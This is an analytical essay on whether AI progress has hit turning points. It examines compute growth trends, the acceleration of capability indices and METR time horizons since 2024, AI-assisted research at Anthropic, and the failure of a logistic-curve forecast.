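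The yearly multiple fell by more than half, from 11.5 to 5, but the doubling time only lengthened from 3.4 months to 5.2, and the growth rate k fell by about a third. Growth was still exponential, and the slower trend could last longer. A tenfold increase in budget sustains the trend for 1.1 years if spending has to multiply by 8.2 each year, and for 1.8 years if it has to multiply by 3.5.

Lohn and Musser correctly predicted that the old rate of compute growth would not last, and they expected growth to slow rather than stop. But they also expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. Compute has kept growing massively since then, so their advice that governments favour training researchers over buying computing power rested partly on a wrong forecast.

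When growth in compute slowed, AI's abilities did not disappoint as some had expected. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, had pointed out that OpenAI's trend could be bad news. If compute had grown faster than people thought, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and progress should slow once the growth did. That reasoning is sound for a burst of investment, but GPT-3, which was well below the trend line, could write passable computer code although nobody had designed it to. Better methods also helped. By 2018, according to CSET, developers could match AlexNet's performance with a twenty-fifth of the compute it had needed in 2012.

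### A burst that ended, or an unusual sample

The game-playing programs are at the far right of OpenAI's chart, where an extreme value tilts a fitted line most. AlphaGo Master, a version of DeepMind's Go program from January 2017, used about 22 times the compute of any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as Master later that year. Developers of language models took years to use as much compute. A fitted line therefore looks too steep if it ends with these programs and too flat if it starts with them.

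Sevilla and colleagues tested this with 123 systems, about eight times as many as OpenAI's 15. They found a doubling time of 3.7 months for the years OpenAI covered, so OpenAI's result was not a fluke of its small sample. From December 2017 to February 2022 the doubling time was 4.5 months. A single line fitted to both periods gives 5.7 months, slower growth than in either, because the line for the earlier period ends at 10²¹ operations and the line for the later one starts at 5 × 10¹⁹. The sample has twice as many systems after 2017 as before it, and many of the later ones are small, which lowered the middle of the range even though the largest systems had not shrunk. A new line started in December 2017 therefore shows almost no slowdown, even though a single line from 2012 gives a much lower growth rate.

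"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" favors the explanation that a separate group of systems, trained with far more compute, appeared in late 2015, and that OpenAI mixed this group with ordinary research systems. On this account, the training compute of ordinary systems kept doubling every five or six months throughout, while that of the larger systems doubled every ten. But the researchers first picked out the larger systems by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that matched, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

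Epoch AI returned to the question with data up to May 2024 and a simpler definition of the frontier, the ten largest models at any time. The presence of a break depends on which systems are included:

| Systems | Break in the trend | Growth per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models since 2010 | None clearly needed | 4.1 times throughout |
| Ten largest models | 2018 | 3.3 times |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 2018 | 4.2 times |
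| Ten largest language models since June 2017 | Mid-2020 | 5.0 times |

Leaving out the two Go programs makes the slowdown smaller but doesn't remove it. The break appeared in all 1,000 of Epoch AI's resamplings of the data, with or without those programs. An unusual sample therefore explains only part of the slowdown, and some real burst did end. The burst was probably smaller than OpenAI's figure of 11.5-fold growth a year suggests, since the training compute of the ten largest models grew 6.9-fold a year between 2010 and June 2020.

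The language models suggest how such a burst arises. In 2017 they were small compared with the largest AI systems, so developers could scale them up quickly with existing chips and methods. Growth slowed once they reached the frontier, around the time of GPT-3. Epoch AI tentatively offers a similar account for the field as a whole. In 2010 researchers were using far less computing power than they could have obtained. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, and Epoch AI thinks developers needed large dedicated clusters only beyond about 10²², or 20,000 times as many.

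A longer view of the same data shows a break that did last. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, or grew by 1.5 times a year, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Since then it has grown by 4 to 5 times a year. That is a knee in the strict sense, and the burst of the mid-2010s sits on top of it. OpenAI found no comparable breaks earlier on: the booms and winters in AI funding had little effect on the compute that researchers used to train learning systems. (Expert systems are not part of the series.)

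An observer in 2018 could have told a burst of investment from a turning point only by looking at how much the growth cost, because recent data alone are too noisy. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.4 a year from February 2022 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8. Even with more than two years of new models, that interval included OpenAI's original rate.

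## The faster progress since 2024

In 2024, training compute for leading language models kept growing at its usual rate, but the models' abilities began to improve faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. This is the best-documented candidate for a turning point in AI progress, because more than one measure shows it and the faster pace has lasted over two years.

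### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves by how well they predicted later data, because a close fit to past data is a poor guide to the future.

The test used four measures. Two already existed: the ECI, which Epoch AI extended back to March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two itself, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks that a model solves by writing code. For these it estimated each model's ability by assuming that the chance of a correct answer is

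1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If a = 1 and the model is two units stronger than that, the chance is 88%.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure, with t as the number of years since the first observation:

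| Curve | Form | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can jump once and change once |
| Broken line | One line, or two with a breakpoint | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
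| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Keeps rising, faster for a larger p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted all eight curves to data up to June 2024 and measured their errors on later AI models. It then added the next observation and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. To check that no single AI model determined the ranking, it left out one observation at a time and ranked the curves again. With daily data, it left out a continuous tenth of the series instead. A curve counted among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns.

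Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit those three best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The result also held when Epoch AI filled in the days between releases, so more frequent releases alone do not explain it.

The test is much better at showing that progress sped up than at showing how. If one curve rises at a constant 15 points a year and another starts at that rate but its rate increases by 3 points a year every year, they differ by less than 0.4 points after six months. The 90% interval for a leading model's ECI score is much wider, at about 3 points either way. Epoch AI reports that several other accelerating curves also performed well and that it could not determine a precise growth rate. None of the eight curves levels off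 towards a ceiling, so the test can't show whether an S-curve would have done better.

### WeirdML and the limits of the finding

A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML, and Epoch AI offers two explanations. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

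Progress on WeirdML has still been fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the scores into task lengths and finds that these have doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Whether progress sped up or slowed down depends on where one divides the data. If the dividing point is Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), the doubling time falls from 5.3 months to 4.6. If it is the next model, o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released three months later, the doubling time rises from 3.8 months to 6.5. This sensitivity gives the second explanation some support.

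Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on both. Because a computer can check the answers automatically, both are well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and developers reward the correct ones. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest ECI scores of any model. This result is for one date, so it doesn't show whether office work improved faster after 2024, but it does show that a high ECI score can overstate a model's usefulness.

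Even within the ECI, scores differ by field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a record 170 points for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, three fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

### METR's doubling times and the choice of starting date

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave three doubling times for the time horizon: about 196 days over the full series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 3.6, 6.9 or 17 each year. The three estimates use data with the same end date and differ only in their starting date.

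A single change of pace is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the horizon doubled every eight months until the end of 2023 and every three months from then until the end of 2025. The slope of a least-squares line through evenly spaced points is a weighted average of the two rates. The weight on the later rate is 3f² − 2f³, where f is the share of the period after the change.

| Start of the fit | Weight of the later rate | Doubling time in the example | METR's estimate |
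|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20% | 6.0 months | 6.4 months |
| 2023 | 74% | 3.6 months | 4.3 months |
| 2024 | 100% | 3.0 months | 2.9 months |

The doubling times of six and 3.6 months in the example are averages over two different periods, and the horizon never doubled at either rate. If there was a break, the estimate since 2024 is the best guide to the current pace, but it is based on the fewest models and is the most affected by chance. A pace that rose continuously would also give shorter doubling times for later starting dates, so it's impossible to tell from METR's three numbers alone whether the pace rose once or kept rising.

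Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of growth rate. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* compares earlier estimates that time horizons have doubled every seven months since 2019 and every four months since 2024. At the faster rate, AI systems could do a month of software work (167 hours) by the end of 2027, and at the slower rate by the end of 2029.

Newer time horizons help only a little in choosing between the rates. The website Globaia, which charts METR's data up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, almost the same as in January. By April the best model had a horizon of roughly 17 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were getting harder to measure as they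 improved.

### One step up, or a pace that keeps rising

The ECI has no such upper limit yet. The table uses record scores published by Epoch AI.

| Period | Change in the best score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 126.2 to 130.0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 (December 2024) | 130.0 to 142.7 | 26 |
| o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 142.7 to 150.0 | 11 |
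| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 150.0 to 162.5 | 15 |

The second row shows a jump of almost 13 points in the record in six months, about two years' worth of progress at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for models without reasoning. The pace then slowed but remained much faster than before the jump. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 in September 2026, the gain was about 15 points a year. In an update on 5 November, Epoch AI put the average since the first reasoning models at 14 points a year. Until the autumn of 2026, then, the ECI showed one increase in slope and no further acceleration.

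The size of the acceleration is less certain. Epoch AI recalculates all scores when it adds models and benchmarks, keeping only Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scores 126 in the table above but 122 in the edition that Globaia shows. Changing only that score to 122 would raise the pace in the first row from 3 points a year to 6, which would make the acceleration smaller.

Two newer readings suggest that the pace may have risen again. Globaia reports 174 points for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Growth of 15 points a year from GPT-5 would have put the record at about 169 by then, so the new score came about four months early. However, this is only one model, and growth slowed within months of a similar jump in late 2024.

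The other reading comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and three colleagues, who worked with Anthropic's internal data for more than eleven weeks. They used the company's own version of the ECI and included models it had not released. Globaia gives the slopes as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

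That interval leaves out the effect of the analysts' choices. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. That figure is closer to the pace of the field if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and then caught up, but it is too low if the rivals' older models owed more of their scores to training aimed at benchmarks.

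A single jump can also look like faster progress, because a straight line drawn across it is steeper than the trend on either side. Claude Mythos, a family of models larger than Anthropic's Opus line, may have been such a jump when Anthropic introduced it in spring 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that public models alone could show one jump at Mythos and the same rate of progress before and after, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. On that reading, progress at Anthropic sped up, but by less than METR's main figure.

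### Reasoning as a new method

The simplest explanation for the acceleration in 2024 is a new way of building models. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted later scores better than a single line did. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so each unit of compute produced more progress than before. If training compute is the right measure of effort, this points to a new S-curve rather than a burst of investment.

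The dates do not match exactly. Epoch AI's earlier analysis puts the break in the ECI in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, but the fitting method may explain the gap. When two connected lines are fitted to data with a sudden jump, the best place for them to meet is before the jump, so that the second line can rise through it.

Models without reasoning also improved faster in 2024, so reasoning may not explain all of the faster progress. Their best score rose by 2 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o (May 2024), and then by 11 a year until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The first figure is very uncertain, because GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130. If GPT-4's true score were 121, the first figure would be 7 points a year. Epoch AI also says the split between the two kinds of model is not clean, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing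 power per answer within the same few months.

### Reinforcement learning from a small base

Those two changes suggest a reason the faster progress might not last. If developers spent little on reinforcement learning before 2024, they could multiply that spending quickly without multiplying their total budget. Progress would be fast while reinforcement learning's share of compute grew, and would slow once that share was large.

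Suppose, for illustration, that reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a model's training compute and grows 100-fold a year, while the total grows fivefold. Its share after t years is

1% × (100/5)^t = 1% × 20^t

which reaches 20% after one year and 100% after about a year and a half. From then on it can grow no faster than the total. If every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds the same number of points, its contribution falls by about two thirds, because growth drops from two powers of ten a year to 0.7. Growth in training compute as a whole may have slowed for a similar reason after the burst of the mid-2010s.

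The pattern across subjects fits this explanation. Scores began rising faster in subjects where computers can check the answers, but not on WeirdML, which tests models under conditions that recent training has neglected. However, the introduction of reinforcement learning as a new method would produce the same pattern, so this evidence does not favour a burst over a lasting change.

The timing is evidence against a burst that has already ended. With the numbers above, progress would have slowed by the spring of 2026, but the ECI rose about as fast from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 as it had from the first reasoning models to GPT-5. A slower expansion from an even smaller base could still be under way. Developers do not publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

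Another possible burst was in chip sales. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Chips take time to install and use, so the 2023 surge could have contributed to the faster progress of 2024. But if it had been the main cause, progress should have slowed again as the growth in sales did.

### AI that speeds up its own research

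If AI systems help researchers build better AI systems, progress can speed up and stay fast, because each improvement makes the next one easier. That would be a turning point, but it can't explain the acceleration in 2024. In August 2025, a year after the acceleration, AI was still only assisting with most of the work at Anthropic.

That description comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which Globaia explains in detail. Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate how much of each one Claude did, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). Claude "leads" a task when it takes a high-level request, does most of the work and has a person approve the result. The share of work that Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 12% in May and 26% in August. No task was fully automated. Claude's ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time, while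 two staff members rating the same task agreed 35% of the time.

Anthropic's own estimates of its speed-up stopped short of a doubling, although its progress should have accelerated more sharply over those months if research had sped up in proportion to the share of work that AI led. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. A large change in the share of tasks that AI leads can come with a small change in pace, because research can still wait for experiments to finish or for people to decide what to try. The technology writer Ramez Naam made a similar objection in *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (September 2026), where he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

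In its November report, METR gave more weight to AI, attributing to it most of the speed-up in October 2026, perhaps about 80%, although other causes probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. METR is "confident that the acceleration was not due to" faster scaling of training compute, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

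Training compute is only part of what a company uses, however. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's figure gives this too little credit. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems. If AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles its research compute to match, progress doubles. Labour contributes a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, and compute a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37. If the two together account for METR's 80%, AI's own share is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share at less than half.

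Tadepalli's distinction between help from AI systems and extra research compute is useful for telling a turning point from a burst of investment, even if AI also caused the extra compute because better assistants made more experiments worth running. Once a company has built AI systems, their help costs comparatively little to keep, but research compute has to keep growing to keep adding to the pace of progress, and someone has to pay for that growth.

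The equation can also be used to check employees' estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true of all research labour, progress would be 12^0.55, or 3.9, times as fast even without extra compute, about double what METR measured. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

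METR's estimate is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this difficulty and agreed that AI speeds up the company's research, but said the exact amount was hard to determine, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3, and notes that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, nevertheless judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

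There is evidence that AI contributed to the pace of progress at Anthropic in 2026, but much weaker evidence that its contribution will keep growing. Globaia cites writers at Scheme who point out that METR's data fit a one-time jump as well as they fit a loop in which each gain speeds up the next.

### What each cause predicts

The causes imply different scores for late 2027. The table starts from 174 points in November 2026 and assumes the whole field moves at the stated pace.

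| Cause | Expected pace | ECI record in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning is a new method with room left | Stays at about 15 points a year | 189 |
| Reinforcement learning was catching up from a small base | Falls back towards 6 to 8 points a year | 180 to 182 |
| AI gave research a one-time boost | Stays at METR's figure of about 29 points a year | 203 |
| AI keeps speeding up research | Rises above 29 points a year | More than 203 |

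Each score has an error of about 3 points, so the gap between two scores is uncertain by about 4.5 points. Observers would need roughly four months to tell a rate of 29 points a year from 15, and about seven months to tell 15 from 7. A new jump in scores during that time would delay the answer.

It would take longer to see whether the faster pace is a one-time boost or a loop in which each gain speeds up the next, but the difference would matter more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, fed METR's finding into its model, according to Globaia. 2027 will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate if the pace holds at double that rate, while the model gives four to five years' worth if there is a loop. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the assessment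 and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

A gain from one cause can also mask a decline in another. If the gains from reinforcement learning fade while AI becomes more useful to researchers, the ECI could keep rising by 15 points a year, as if a single new method were driving it. To separate the causes, an observer would need to know how much compute developers use for reinforcement learning and for experiments, and how much progress each produces, but companies keep most of those figures secret.

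## An S-curve fitted to AI task lengths in early 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and dated the inflection point to 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. The curve levels off at between three and four hours. METR then measured about 12 hours for a model released in the same month as the paper, so the forecast failed almost at once. The paper holds up better on its stated aim, which was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are.

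### One curve for 15 models

The data cover 15 models that led the field when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Over that period the time horizon rose from two seconds to almost three hours. The curve is

h = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where h is the time horizon in minutes and t₀ is the date of the inflection. Ge and colleagues chose L, k and t₀ to minimise the mean squared error, which is the gap in minutes between the curve and each measurement, squared and then averaged over the models.

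The ceiling, L, is twice the curve's value at the inflection on 6 June 2025. METR measured a task length of 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A straight line between the two gives 103 minutes on 6 June, so L is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. The curve typically misses the measurements by about five minutes, and each minute of error at the inflection changes L by two, so this estimate should be close.

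Only three models in the sample came out after the supposed inflection. The table gives values from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) for the older set of tasks, which Ge and colleagues used.

| Model | Released | Time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 48–165 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 | 48–235 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 68–281 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | 81–411 |
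| Claude Opus 4.5 (not in the sample) | November 2025 | 289 | 110–1,268 |

The horizon grew by about 12 minutes a month from o3 to GPT-5, and by about 10 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That small drop is almost the only evidence that the inflection point has already passed. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by 42 minutes a month. METR had published the Opus 4.5 figure at least eleven days before the paper's date, and with that model included, the monthly gain was still rising when the data ended.

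Opus 4.5's result did not refute the curve by itself, since its interval is wide enough to include the ceiling. But the intervals of the other recent models are wide too, and a difference of two minutes a month is far too small to detect with intervals that wide.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues did not rely on the single curve alone. They also proposed a reason why growth might look exponential and then stop, namely that reasoning is a separate technology which multiplies what the underlying model can do:

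h = c · b(t) · (1 + g · r(t))

Here b is base ability, r is reasoning ability, and c and g are constants. Both b and r follow logistic curves from 0 to 1, and r is zero for a model without reasoning. If g were 19, fully developed reasoning would multiply the time horizon by 20, regardless of the model's base ability.

The fit put the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning ability at 6 June 2026. On this account, scaling up data and model size drove the early growth until it became too expensive, and reasoning drove growth after that. Progress would level off after mid-2026 unless researchers found something else as useful as reasoning.

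The cost of scaling is a doubtful explanation, because Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models kept growing fivefold a year through this period.

The data also provide little evidence about the split between the two abilities. The last leading model without reasoning that clearly belongs to the sample is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month before the fitted inflection of base ability. After that, METR measured almost only reasoning models, whose results reflect the product of the two abilities rather than either one separately. The split therefore depends mostly on the assumed shapes of the curves. The fitted inflection of reasoning ability was also more than six months after the last data point, so estimating it had all the problems of dating a turning point in advance.

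The paper supports the model with a theorem about products of S-curves. Take n logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1 and a growth rate of 1, whose inflections come at equal intervals α of at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − nα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Up to x = 0, all n curves are still growing exponentially and the product grows roughly as e^(nx). From there to the last inflection it is roughly

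exp(−(α/2) · (n − x/α)²)

and after the last inflection it stays between 1/4 and 1. Ge and colleagues describe the middle phase as continued exponential growth, though they add that the rate declines. Differentiating the exponent gives a growth rate of n − x/α, which falls all the way from n to zero. With two curves and α = 6, the exact growth rate is 2 at the start, 1.5 at the first inflection, 1 halfway between the inflections and 0.5 at the last one.

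A product of logistic curves is a poor match for METR's data, where growth was faster after 2024 than before. On a logarithmic scale a logistic curve only bends downward, and multiplying such curves adds their logarithms, so their product only bends downward too. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted can bend upward for a time because of the 1 in its bracket. The bracket stays close to 1 while g · r is small, then starts to grow as reasoning begins to have an effect. The fitted model can therefore reproduce the acceleration of 2024, but the theorem does not cover that model.

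Neither version gives independent evidence of a plateau, because the product of a fixed number of curves with ceilings must also have a ceiling. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is built into their model and say that only knowledge of the field can settle whether another breakthrough is coming.

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) had earlier fitted a sum of S-curves, rather than a product, to cumulative counts of well-known AI systems and of AI papers up to 2023. They put the fastest growth at around 2024 and expected deep learning to decline around 2035 to 2040 without a fundamental innovation. Their turning point also falls almost exactly where the data end, and a count of papers is a better measure of how much researchers publish than of what AI systems can do.

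### Errors in minutes

To compare the curves, Ge and colleagues calculated each one's mean squared error in minutes:

| Curve | Target of the fit | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | Time horizon in minutes | 27 |
| Base × reasoning, logistic | Success on individual tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithm of the time horizon | 340 |
| Base × reasoning, flexible splines | Success on individual tasks | 512 |
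| Base × reasoning, exponential | Success on individual tasks | 2,875 |

The gap between 27 and 340 is weaker support for an S-curve than it appears, because the single logistic curve is the only one in the table fitted to the quantity in the last column. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where an estimate of half the true value counts as the same size of error for a two-second horizon as for a two-hour one.

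When the curve is fitted in minutes, the early models barely affect the result. A single curve with a ceiling of 206 minutes and k of about 3 a year fits the 2025 models, but it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 15 seconds in March 2023, while METR measured 5.4 minutes. The curve is too low by a factor of about 20, yet this adds only 27 squared minutes to the total squared error. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would add 300.

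Minimizing squared errors in minutes gives the most weight to the least certain measurements, because METR's measurement errors grow with the horizon. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max spans 330 minutes, while the one for GPT-4 spans 8. Fitting in minutes does have some justification, since an inflection point is a feature of the curve on a linear scale.

Fitting an exponential to METR's published horizons in minutes reduces its error from 340 to below 100, so most of the gap comes from the target rather than the shape of the curve. Some of the rest comes from the logistic curve's extra parameter, which lets it follow the points more closely even if its shape is wrong.

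The last row of the table also supports this. A product of exponentials includes METR's exponential as a special case, because the reasoning term can have no effect. If both curves had been fitted to task lengths in minutes, the more flexible one could not have done worse, yet its error is eight times as large.

Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the fits had different targets. They also acknowledge that their models have more parameters than METR's and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

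The choice of scale can also lead to the opposite conclusion. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, an online post, reports that a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date may fit the time horizons better than an exponential. A commenter noted that the code fitted this curve by least squares on the original scale too. When a few recent models dominate a fit, their exact time horizons can determine whether it predicts a plateau or explosive growth.

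### The next models

The table compares METR's later measurements with the single S-curve and with an exponential that starts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and doubles every 196 days, METR's long-run rate.

| Model | Measured | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.8 hours | 2.7 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 3.0 hours | 3.8 hours |
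| Claude Mythos Preview (March 2026) | at least 16 hours | 3.1 hours | 4.3 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.6 includes a correction, made at the time of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), that lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. Even with that correction, Opus 4.6's time horizon was three and a half times the curve's ceiling, and Mythos Preview's was more than four and a half times. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander reproduces a chart by the online commentator Tenobrus that marks the next model after the paper with a star, to show how quickly results exceeded the forecast.

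The exponential did only slightly better. By February 2026 it was too low by a factor of three, and the S-curve by a factor of four. Part of both gaps comes from METR's switch to a new set of tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. But both curves were too low mainly because the horizon was growing much faster than its long-run average. METR estimates that it has doubled every 89 days since 2024. Extrapolating at that pace from Opus 4.5's horizon on the new tasks gives 9 hours for February and 13 for March, which is much closer to the measured values.

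The model with separate base and reasoning abilities also projected too low a horizon. Ge and colleagues say that its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flatten, so at the start of 2026 both curves implied a horizon of about four hours. Because the curves were still so close, the error isn't evidence about which has the better shape.

The results of early 2026 rule out a ceiling at three or four hours, but they also support the warning about exponential forecasts. A forecast based on the seven-month doubling time would have been far too low within three months, whereas Ge and colleagues expected such forecasts to be too high. The conference version of their paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), has a firmer title and still places the inflection in the past, which is hard to defend after Opus 4.6. It also calls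 for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts, which the failure of both curves supports.

The idea of breaking progress into components also holds up, even if the fitted dates do not. It lets forecasters ask how much further each method can go, rather than when a line will bend. Alexander asks anyone who predicts a plateau from a model of the process whether they have worked out the obvious things, such as how fast data centres are growing and algorithms are improving. Separating base ability from reasoning ability is a step towards such a model, but in the equation each depends only on the date. The equation leaves out computing power, money and research, so it cannot show what would make either ability level off.

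### Four curves through the same points

METR had been cautious about S-curves from the start. Its main paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gives no date for an inflection in its appendix on curve shapes, though Ge and colleagues write that METR ruled out a plateau in the near future because its own logistic fit put the inflection far ahead. Kwa, West and colleagues say that the early part of any logistic curve looks very much like an exponential, and that without signs of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". They also decided against curves with more parameters, because they had only 12 leading models and a straight line on a logarithmic scale already explained at least 96% of the variation.

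A good fit of this kind does not rule out other curves. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis posted online, tested four curves on METR's newer data, up to GPT-5.2. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a trend to the estimates. The re-analysis instead estimates everything together from the successes and failures on individual tasks. It gives each task a difficulty that depends on how long people need for it, though tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. It also gives each AI model an ability, and ability across models follows one of the four curves over time.

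In this model, ability corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so if ability rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially. The table shows when each curve reaches tasks that take a person a month.

| Ability over time | Time horizon | Month-long tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | Faster than exponential | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
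| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | – |

All four curves fit the data about equally well. The intervals show only the uncertainty within each curve, and the choice between curves matters far more, since one of them almost never reaches the forecast task length. The curves disagree more about longer tasks. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, the linear curve gives mid-2032 and the quadratic one the end of 2029. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at some date, but the estimate of that date hardly moved from the starting assumption because the data contained almost no information about it.

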